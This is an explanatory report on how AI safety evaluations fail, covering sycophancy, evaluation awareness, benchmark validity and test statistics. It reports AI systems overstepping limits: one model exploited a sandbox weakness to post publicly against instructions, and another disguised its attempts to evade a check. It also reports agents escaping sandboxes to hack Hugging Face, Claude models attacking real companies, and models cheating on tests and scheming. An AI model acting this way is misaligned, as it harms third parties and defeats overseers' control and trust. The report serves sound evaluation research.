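The A/B result should have carried less weight. People often like being agreed with, at least at first, and training had partly rewarded the model for winning their approval. A test that measured approval was therefore likely to go well whether or not the model gave good advice.

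OpenAI had good test results but a few experts were uneasy, and it launched the update. It later described this as "the wrong call". Staff watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

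The danger was already known. OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots. Outside OpenAI, Ren and colleagues had included a benchmark for a narrow form of sycophancy in their 2024 study of safetywashing. But OpenAI had no rule requiring such a test before launch.

OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it couldn't measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It said volunteers would try some new versions early, and that it would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. It hadn't announced this update because it expected the changes to be subtle.

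Even in hindsight, it is hard to judge whether OpenAI should have listened to its expert testers, because the company didn't report how often they feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be harmless. Their unease is a valuable warning if that happens once a year, but a poor reason to stop a launch if it happens with every second update. A new sycophancy test guards only against a fault that OpenAI now knows about. The company acknowledged that its evaluations wouldn't catch everything and that it would still learn about some problems from real use.

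### A model that didn't give up

In 2026 an OpenAI model that could work on one problem for a very long time without help disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI gave some of its staff access to the model and monitored what happened. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), the model then behaved in ways that the company's existing tests hadn't revealed.

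When this model came up against a restriction, it often kept looking for a way round it, whereas earlier models usually stopped and reported back. In one case OpenAI asked it to work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on the company's internal Slack. The contest's instructions were to post results on a public website. The model followed those instead, and spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox that let it post there. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it to set new records.

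In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When an automated check blocked its first attempt, it disguised the next one and wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so to evade the check.

OpenAI explains that it had designed its tests for models that work for shorter periods. A model that works for days has many more chances to do something it shouldn't. It can also reach a forbidden result through a series of steps that each look acceptable, so a safeguard that checks one action at a time may approve them all. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, which a ten-minute test is unlikely to reveal.

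OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to keep to its instructions for longer, and built a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it. To check the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported no serious attempts to get round the safeguards.

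This is fairly good evidence that the fixes helped with the kinds of failure OpenAI had already seen. It is weaker evidence about new kinds, because the company used the same incidents to build the safeguards and choose the tasks. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour when OpenAI reran a task, so some of the improvement may have been due to chance.

OpenAI presents the episode as a success for gradual release, and in one respect it was, because the public never used the faulty version. But METR's argument about internal use applies, because staff were already using the model when the failures appeared, and one of its unauthorised actions reached a public website.

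### The same model in two places

Tests can also differ from real use in more ordinary ways. Most benchmarks send questions to a model through its API, which lets one program use another, while most people use a chat product built around the model. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) checked whether this makes a difference.

They took 401 questions from two benchmarks: BBQ, which tests for social bias, and SafetyBench, which covers seven kinds of safety problem. They put each question to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant through the API and through ChatGPT, each with and without web search. They ran every combination three times within the same week, which produced 4,812 answers.

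Without web search, ChatGPT was less accurate than the API on both benchmarks, but only by two or three percentage points. With search on, ChatGPT was more accurate than the API on one of them. Search reduced accuracy by up to eight points. The model also sometimes refused a question in one setting and answered it in the other.

A difference of two points may not matter much, but the effect of web search could. If a developer tests a model without search and then sells it with search, its published score may be several points too high. The difference in refusals is more worrying, because a developer might count on a refusal that doesn't happen in the product. The study covered only one model and single questions, so it can't show how large these differences are in other models or in long conversations. It also used ChatGPT while logged out, so it didn't measure the effects of memory and personal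 settings.

### When a model recognises the test

If a model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, it may behave differently, much as drivers often slow down when they see a speed camera. The test then gives a poor idea of how the model usually behaves.

Researchers have two main ways to measure whether a model recognises a test. One is to read the reasoning the model writes before it answers and count how often it mentions that the situation may be a test. This is simple, but it misses any recognition the model doesn't write down. The other is to add or remove clues that the situation is a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This comes closer to showing cause and effect, though a clue may change behaviour for some other reason.

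In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that the developer doesn't want, before acting. OpenAI reported that the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, but that rare, serious failures remained. It warned that the models might also have become better at recognising tests. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) likewise says that this complicated the results. If some of the improvement came from recognising tests, that part may disappear when people use the models for real work.

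In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at Apollo Research, described evidence that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Removing this awareness led to more covert behaviour, and adding it led to less. Hobbhahn also said that awareness had risen from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI model. The two models come from different developers, and the second was part of a single training experiment, so comparing the figures doesn't show how quickly awareness is growing in released models.

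The most detailed public figures come from *Evaluation Faking* (2025), in which Fan, Zhang and colleagues tested 17 models whose weights anyone can download, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they sent each model 313 forbidden requests framed as role-play meant to get past its safeguards. They recorded how often the model answered safely and how often its reasoning mentioned a test. Another language model checked the reasoning for such mentions, and its results matched human judgement in 95% of 400 sample cases.

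The researchers repeated this with different clues. In one version they told the model it was undergoing a formal evaluation and explained the subject and scoring. In another they gave it records of its five most recent test questions. They then repeated that version, adding a false statement that no test was taking place.

| Safe answers (answers whose reasoning mentioned a test) | No clues | Told it was a test | Records of recent tests | Same records, plus a denial |
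|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 3% (0%) | 78% (74%) | 92% (97%) | 72% (6%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55% (3%) | 100% (94%) | 93% (55%) | 74% (11%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% (6%) | 34% (80%) | 7% (92%) | 2% (7%) |
| QwQ-32B | 9% (12%) | 40% (43%) | 58% (60%) | 20% (21%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% (0%) | 10% (1%) | 23% (0%) | 11% (0%) |

With no clues, the models rarely mentioned a test. QwQ-32B did so most often, in 12% of cases. The large effects appeared only when the researchers gave strong clues, which people designing a good test would try to avoid.

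The figures also suggest that recognizing a test does not fully explain the safer answers. When Fan and colleagues told Mistral Large that it was not being tested, mentions of a test fell from 97% to 6%, but safe answers fell only from 92% to 72%. Records full of dangerous requests might by themselves make a model more cautious, and telling a model that a test is about safety also reminds it to be safe. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned a test in 92% of cases with the records but answered safely in only 7%, so recognition may change very little. QwQ-32B best fits the effect that Fan and colleagues describe, because its safe answers and its mentions of a test rose and fell together.

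Fan and colleagues conclude that recognition is more common in larger models and in those trained to reason step by step. The evidence on size is fairly consistent, since models below about 32 billion parameters hardly changed. The evidence on reasoning is less consistent. The Llama and Qwen comparisons support the conclusion, but of the two DeepSeek models, the one without special reasoning training reacted more strongly to the clues.

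O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites work by OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic as showing that leading models can very reliably tell tests from real use. This is consistent with the low rates that Fan and colleagues found without clues, because they tested other models and counted only what the models wrote down. A model might be able to tell the difference but seldom mention it.

How reliable a good test result is depends on how often the model recognises the test and how much that changes its behaviour. Suppose a model breaks a rule 10% of the time when it treats a situation as real, but only 1% of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises the test in 80% of cases, testers will measure a rate of 2.8%, while the rate in real use will be 10%. If recognising the test doesn't change the model's behaviour, the result is as reliable as it would be if the model hadn't recognised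 it.

Developers usually know the first of these figures better than the second. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, left its sandbox less often than earlier models but said more often that it suspected a test, and counting those remarks can't show how much of the improvement is real. Such suspicion casts less doubt on a finding that a model misbehaves, since a model that knows testers are watching has, if anything, more reason to behave.

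Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings, so that they depend less on behavior the model can control. O'Brien also wants developers to keep models' reasoning readable and to strengthen safeguards after release in case a test was misleading, though these safeguards don't help with harm before release.

### The case for testing earlier

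In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR argued that powerful AI models, unlike cars, can endanger the public before release. Crash-testing cars before sale works because an unsold car in a factory isn't much of a danger to the public. But an unreleased AI model could be stolen, or staff could misuse it. A model with unwanted goals could also sabotage research or copy itself to other computers while the company was still training it or using it internally.

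METR compares this with research on dangerous germs and with nuclear technology, where safety rules apply long before there is a product to sell. Training is also harder to undo than release. A company can withdraw a model from the public, but thieves can steal the model once it exists, even if nobody uses it.

METR therefore wanted companies to forecast what a model will be able to do before they train it, and to test for dangerous abilities before many employees use it. It also asked for better security, monitoring of internal use and protection for whistleblowers. It still wanted companies to test before release, which it thought could prevent many kinds of misuse. UK AISI has similarly argued for testing at intervals throughout a model's life. It would test again when a model in training overtakes the best existing ones, when a developer adds a feature such as web search, and when outside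 research gives users new ways to draw out a model's abilities.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments*, published on 5 July 2026, argues more narrowly that a scheming model could escape detection in its finished form under two conditions. The model would have to be good enough at choosing when to misbehave that it never did so visibly while people had effective oversight. Its reasoning would also have to be too hard to understand for anyone to predict what it would do in other circumstances.

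A model might reach that state gradually. An earlier checkpoint could show signs of scheming that it hadn't yet learned to hide, and these signs could disappear by the end of training. Developers might help remove them by training the model on examples of nicer reasoning when they see alarming reasoning in a checkpoint. Each repair can be sensible, but after many of them the model may have learned to produce reassuring text while its behaviour stays the same. Someone who tests only the finished model would see that text and miss the earlier signs.

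Apollo Research proposes that outsiders examine the training itself, at three depths:

1. **Checkpoints.** They test the model at different points in training. A developer can run the tests for them and send back the results.
2. **Data.** They study what the model learned from, including its practice tasks and how the developer scored its attempts. This could show whether the training actually rewarded scheming.
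3. **Decisions.** They review a log of the problems the developer noticed during training and what it did about each one.

Much of this work could happen during training, so it needn't delay a release. But data inspections would expose some of a company's most valuable secrets, so Apollo Research suggests starting with small samples or old training runs.

The main weakness of the argument is that nobody has yet seen a scheming model of this kind outside experiments. Apollo Research says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and that it isn't clear how to test for it even with perfect access. Apollo also plans to carry out such assessments, so it stands to benefit from demand for them. Still, examining checkpoints takes little effort compared with the harm it might prevent, and the argument requires only that they sometimes show something the finished model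 doesn't.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a failure of this kind. The model mainly responsible was never meant for release, so a test just before release would not have taken place.

OpenAI began training several research models in May and June. It ran many copies of each as agents on separate tasks in separate sandboxes. Most of the agents were not allowed to use the internet or talk to each other, but they found ways to do both through a piece of software that the sandboxes shared. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describe what followed.

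| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm about the agents. On-call staff decided that they didn't need to stop the test |
| 5 July | After the shared software broke down, security staff opened an investigation. They closed some gaps and rebuilt the software, which happened to wipe the message board |
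| 8 July | Agents in a new round of tests set up another message board and got back onto the internet |
| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it |
| 19–20 July | Another alarm led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected its agents to the intrusion |

The agents were taking a hacking test with 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these, some of which may have no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents that couldn't solve a task kept trying, and some began to look for the answer in other organisations' systems.

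Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating. But some had read a public description of the test and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they got the answer. The agents went on attacking Hugging Face for days, which could not improve their scores because OpenAI's version of the program did not check this.

Agents ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code, Axios reports. They also broke into part of OpenAI's own network, where they could read 956 stored passwords and other secrets. Some agents refused to take part after reading the message board, and one described the activity there as clearly unethical.

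The danger came partly from the training. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the computers around the task became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Some of these attempts earned rewards, which would have encouraged more of them. Examining that training run in June, as Apollo Research proposes, could have revealed the growing problem. But a team at OpenAI had noticed part of it in May, and the information didn't reach the people who later handled the security investigation. Earlier testing would have helped only if somebody had also acted on the findings.

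The agents also lacked protections that the public versions have. In a test OpenAI designed afterwards, running the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce its tendency to attack surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. This suggests that ordinary ChatGPT users face less danger than the incident implies. It also shows that the model offers little protection without those instructions and software.

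OpenAI said that its late-August system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, but the company had improved that system with hindsight. The July version wasn't running on these tests, and even if it had been, it is less certain that it would have raised the alarm in time. OpenAI now requires such monitoring in all training and tests where models of this strength can use tools. After the most severe alarms, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

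### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. It found six runs, across three separate incidents, in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic announced these incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and disclosed a fourth in September.

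In all three exercises, the model had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, had left the connection open. So unlike OpenAI's agents, the Claude models didn't have to break out of anything to get online.

| Model | What it did | What it did when signs appeared that the target was real |
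|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional one, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put harmful software on a public site for programmers, where 15 real systems ran it within about an hour | Considered that this might be real and wrong, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation |
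| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Mythos 5 mistook the real world for a test, the opposite of the mistake researchers usually worry about. It did so partly because its computer's clock gave the year as 2026, which it treated as proof that somebody had staged the scene. Training models on many simulated emergencies might encourage this mistake. A model that often treats situations as tests may behave better in real tests than it otherwise would, and may behave badly in real life because it assumes nobody can get hurt.

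Anthropic thinks these incidents were closer to mistakes in running the tests than to a fault in the models' goals. That is a fair argument, because the models had false information and were doing what the exercise asked. But Opus 4.7 carried on after it recognised that it was dealing with a real company, so false information can't fully explain its behaviour. Anthropic noted that the newest of the three models behaved best, but also that three incidents are too few to show a trend.

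Anthropic didn't find the earliest incident, which happened in April, until July, after a competitor's disclosure prompted it to look. The two affected organisations it reached hadn't noticed either. Anthropic admitted that it could have caught the problem sooner by checking for internet access before the tests and monitoring them as they ran. According to Axios, Meta also said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

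These cases show a difficulty in making tests more realistic. Giving a model real internet access during a test would show more accurately how it behaves outside the laboratory, and would give it fewer clues that it is being tested. But a model with hacking skills could then attack real people's computers. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the benefits against this risk.

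### Do the predictions come true?

A test result's external validity is how well it holds in real use. A developer can check this directly by predicting before release how often a model will do a particular harmful thing, then counting how often the model does it after release.

OpenAI has done something close to this with its long-running model. It built tests from failures in internal use, and it reports that models which improved on these tests then behaved more safely in use. This is the right kind of evidence, but OpenAI gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how closely improvement on the tests matched improvement in use. Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.1 come from test scenarios and from staff use, but the two sets count different kinds of behaviour, so neither can be used to confirm the other.

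Rare failures make such comparisons harder. The six runs that Anthropic found were about one in every 23,500. If each run failed independently at that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would find no failures about 96% of the time, and testers would need around 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one. But four of the six failures came from a single exercise, and a test that included it would have found the problem quickly. Testing a few well-chosen situations can therefore reveal more than testing many similar ones.

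Some tests before release have caught problems. OpenAI used findings from outside experts to make GPT-4 refuse harmful requests more often, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in internal tests.

Such successes are hard to count against the failures. Users, journalists or a hacked company may reveal what a test missed, but the public usually hears about a problem that a test caught only if the developer discloses it. That makes failures look more common than they are. But developers also have a reason to advertise the problems they caught, and nobody can be sure that those problems would have led to harm. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra, the model might have broken into another company's systems, or it might have caused no trouble.

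## How sound are the measurements?

Many results in system cards are single numbers, such as the 3.1% of scenarios in which Claude Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside its sandbox. How far to trust such a number depends on whether repeating the test would give the same result (reliability) and whether the test measures what its name suggests (construct validity). Even a reliable and valid test can mislead if the testers ran it too few times.

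### Asking again, in the same words or others

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. Encarnación and colleagues compared GPT-5.3 Instant in ChatGPT and through the API, and counted how often three runs of the same question gave different answers. The answers disagreed 6.4% of the time for SafetyBench questions sent through the API without web search, and 21.2% of the time for BBQ questions in ChatGPT with web search. An average score hides much of this variation, because answers that change from right to wrong can cancel out answers that change from wrong to right.

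Refusals were inconsistent too. The model refused only four questions at all, and it refused three of those in only one of three runs. Four questions are too few to measure anything, but they show why repetition matters for safeguards. If a safeguard stops a forbidden request 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰).

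Rewording a question can also change the score. *The Wording Effect* (2026) cites 2024 work by Sclar and colleagues in which changing only the formatting moved accuracy by tens of percentage points. Later results are less dramatic. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), researchers paraphrased the questions in six benchmarks. Most models scored lower on the new wording, but their order stayed largely the same. A largely stable order is good enough for a customer choosing between two models, but less reassuring for a developer whose safety threshold depends on the score itself.

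*PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for breaking into computer systems, was less affected by rewording. The study reworded each prompt once and retested three models. The largest change was a drop of 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1, in one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores. No score for the other two models moved by more than 0.07, and the main conclusions stayed the same. Those models were already old, though, and another rewording might have had a larger effect. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that the leading models were sensitive to wording in much the same way as smaller ones, so the problem may persist in newer models.

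The problem may be worse for agents, which take many steps in a row. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises more than 500 benchmark runs on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The agents often coped well with real technical faults, such as a service that didn't respond, but failed when the researchers reworded an instruction. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks.

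They also explain why accuracy doesn't measure reliability. Two agents might each complete 70% of their tasks. The first always fails at the same three tasks in ten, so its owner can give those tasks to a person. The second has a 70% chance of success at every task, so it will complete a given task five times in a row only about 17% of the time. A benchmark that runs each task once can give both agents the same score.

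### What does a benchmark measure?

A test can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well benchmark makers guard against this. They searched 46,114 papers, published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, for those about language model benchmarks, and kept 445 after screening by a language model and then by human experts. A team of 29 reviewers recorded how each benchmark's makers defined its subject, chose its questions, scored the answers and justified their conclusions.

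| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Some evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| Error estimates or statistical tests when comparing models | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were of concepts that people define differently or can't define clearly. This is a bigger problem for safety than for most subjects, and Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

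The choice of questions can also unintentionally narrow what a benchmark measures. When a mathematics contest forbids calculators, its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score on a benchmark built from such a contest won't show whether a model can handle awkward numbers.

The review also has limits. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, and the review left out tests that companies had released but not published at these conferences. It is therefore better evidence about academic benchmarks in general than about the private tests used in release decisions.

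*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used models' scores to check whether benchmarks are valid. If two benchmarks both measure bias, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks that were too easy or too sensitive to format, and compared the model rankings from the other 48.

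For benchmarks of general ability, such as reasoning and knowledge, the rankings agreed well. For benchmarks of bias, of refusing harmful requests and of recognising unsafe content, correlations between tests of the same subject were often close to zero or negative. A developer could therefore look good or bad on "bias" depending on which test it picked.

BBQ, one of the bias benchmarks that Encarnación and colleagues used, may partly measure reasoning ability. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. An answer of "John" may reflect a stereotype or just poor reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ followed scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

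The scoring method also had a large effect. Benchmarks that use one language model to grade another's free-form answers ranked models similarly, even when they covered different subjects. In one analysis, a shared format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject.

Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. "Bias" may cover several separate problems, and a model can have one without the others. If so, readers can learn little from a single bias score about the problems it leaves out. Some tests also passed the check. Benchmarks of needless refusal, designed to catch overly cautious models, ranked models in roughly the opposite order to benchmarks of refusing harmful requests, as expected if both work.

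### Faulty questions and faulty graders

Even a benchmark with a clear subject can score answers incorrectly. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems, and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

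A model scores too high if it remembers a solution, and too low if a faulty test rejects its correct solution. The audit doesn't show which effect is larger for a given model. In a test of dangerous abilities, an error that lowers the score is more worrying because it makes the model look safer than it is.

Errors in an answer key can distort some results more than others. The Princeton University researchers also used τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, to measure whether agents could tell when they were likely to fail. An agent that confidently gave a correct answer looked overconfident if the key was wrong. When the researchers removed the tasks with known errors, almost every agent appeared better at judging when it was likely to fail.

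A grader that makes few mistakes can still distort a measurement of something rare. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of runs, and an automated grader judges 95% of runs correctly, whether or not the model broke the rule. The grader will catch most violations but also flag 5% of the runs without one, so it will report a violation rate of about 5.9%. If the developer then improves the model until it never breaks the rule, the reported rate will fall only to 5%. To avoid this, someone has to check a sample of the grader's decisions by hand.

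### What a failure shows

A model that completes a dangerous task is capable of it, but one that fails may be capable too. The instructions may have been unclear, a tool may have broken, or the model may have run out of time or refused. Good elicitation makes these explanations less likely, but testers can never be certain that they have ruled them all out.

Desai and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared their results with those of HELM, an older benchmark study. Only three models appeared in both, so the comparison is rough. On ten benchmarks, the two sets of rankings had an average correlation of 0.74. On another four, which needed a free-form answer to match an exact label, the average was only 0.25. The researchers think this was because HELM had shown the models a few worked examples and their own study hadn't. Without examples, a model could apparently lose marks for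 the format of a correct answer.

Test results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten will fail a single test 90% of the time, but over ten independent attempts it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The second figure is more relevant to hacking, where an attacker can often keep trying, and the first is more relevant when someone needs a correct answer the first time.

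Testers can also try too hard. If they adjust their prompts until the model does well on a particular set of questions, the score may not hold for similar questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of government bodies in ten jurisdictions, calls this one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. It suggests dividing the questions into three groups:

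1. **Exploration.** The testers try out a few questions, perhaps two to five, to see how the model responds.
2. **Tuning.** They use about 70–80% of the questions to improve the prompts and settings.
3. **Evaluation.** They keep the remaining 20–30% out of sight until they have finished tuning, and report only the score on these.

This protects against a score that is too high, but it can't show how much better the model would have done with a prompt nobody tried.

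A low score can still be informative if the task was simplified, as Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) point out in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. They discuss HonestCyberEval, a hacking test that shows the model the section of code containing a planted flaw. A real attacker would first have to find that section, so a model that clearly fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed without it. They therefore suggest tiered testing, much as UK AISI tried, with more realistic tests only if the model does well or the result is unclear. The argument works if the failure is convincing, so testers must still check that the model understood the task and didn't simply refuse.

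### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the result depended most on the scoring rule. METR was measuring the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, judged by how long the task would take a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

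The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it put code in its early submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark its work. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. It then calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
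|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

There is a case for each way of scoring cheating. METR normally counts it as failure, because the task was to write working software and a model that steals the answer hasn't done this. But the model may have been able to solve the task honestly, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Leaving out the cheating attempts avoids guessing about this, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can pass tests by any means. This overstates its programming skill, although an ability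 to get round tests is a worry in itself.

Depending on the choice, GPT-5.6 Sol was either roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, at 11.3 hours, or able to do nearly seven weeks of full-time work, at 270 hours. METR didn't treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, based partly on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. METR also noted that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced three other figures.

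### Three successes or six

Chance affects results most when a test is too expensive to run more than a few times. On UK AISI's simulated company network, Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026, and a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 in May. With so few runs, chance alone could explain the apparent doubling of the success rate.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The lower end of the exact interval for 3 successes in 10 is the rate at which a model would get three or more successes only 2.5% of the time, which is about 7%. The upper end is the rate at which it would get three or fewer only 2.5% of the time, which is about 65%. The same calculation for 6 successes in 10 gives a range from about 26% to 88%. The ranges overlap widely, and a true success rate of 45% would fit both results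 well.

Fisher's exact test compares the results directly by calculating how often two equally good versions would differ by at least this much, given nine successes in 20 runs. The successes could fall among the runs in 167,960 ways, all equally likely if the versions are equally good. The April version gets three or fewer successes in 31,060 of these and six or more in another 31,060. Together these make up 37% of the total, so p is about 0.37.

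Ten runs of each version are too few to show whether the versions were equally good. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, testers would need roughly 40 to 50 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. UK AISI's count of completed steps helps because it also uses information from failed runs.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Developers hope to see none of the most serious failures in testing. Seeing none doesn't mean the failure rate is zero, but there is a simple way to calculate how high it could still be.

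Let p be the chance of a failure in one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident, we look for the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3. This gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

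| Runs without a failure | Failure rates ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | Above about 26% (the rule is less accurate for so few runs) |
| 100 | Above about 3% |
| 1,000 | Above about 0.3% |
| 30,000 | Above about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

To claim that a model fails less than once in 10,000 runs, a developer needs about 30,000 independent runs without a failure. If one run fails, the developer needs about 47,000 runs in total to support the same claim.

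By the same rule, a perfect score means little without the number of tests. When given its safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber left alone a service outside its assignment in 100% of tests. The true failure rate could still be as high as 3% if there were 100 tests, but it is probably below 0.01% if there were 30,000.

Test runs are hard to make independent. A developer might write 100 scenarios and run each one 300 times, for a total of 30,000 runs. But if failure depends mostly on the scenario, those runs give little more information than 100 would. And if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, more runs of the same kind will make the estimated failure rate more precise, but it will still be too low.

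### Better statistics, and who uses them

The easiest remedy is to publish an error bar with each score. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score. For a score of 80% on 200 questions, that is about 5.5 percentage points each way. A two-point lead on such a test is weak evidence that the leading model is better.

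The right width for an error bar depends on what the tester wants to claim. NIST's *New Report*, which describes a February 2026 guide to statistical models, separates an AI model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all questions of that kind. The second is more uncertain, because the benchmark might contain unusually easy or difficult questions. NIST found that some pairs of AI models differed significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider set of questions it was meant to represent.

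The guide recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, a technique that other fields already use. In a simple version, the chance P that a model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability, a, and the question's difficulty, d:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a − d

When a model's ability, a, equals a question's difficulty, d, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The method estimates the abilities of all the models and the difficulties of all the questions together, which often gives a more precise result than a plain average. It can also reveal suspicious questions. NIST applied it to 22 leading models and found that the question writers' difficulty labels on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, were a poor guide to how difficult the questions were for the models. The method needs more assumptions than an average, so a badly chosen statistical model can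 give a precise but misleading answer.

It can also separate kinds of inconsistency that an average score doesn't show. Models scored about 83% on each of two tasks, one on simple tables and one on logical arguments. On the tables, they did much better on some questions than on others but were fairly consistent when a question was repeated. On the logical arguments, they were more likely to change their answer when asked again.

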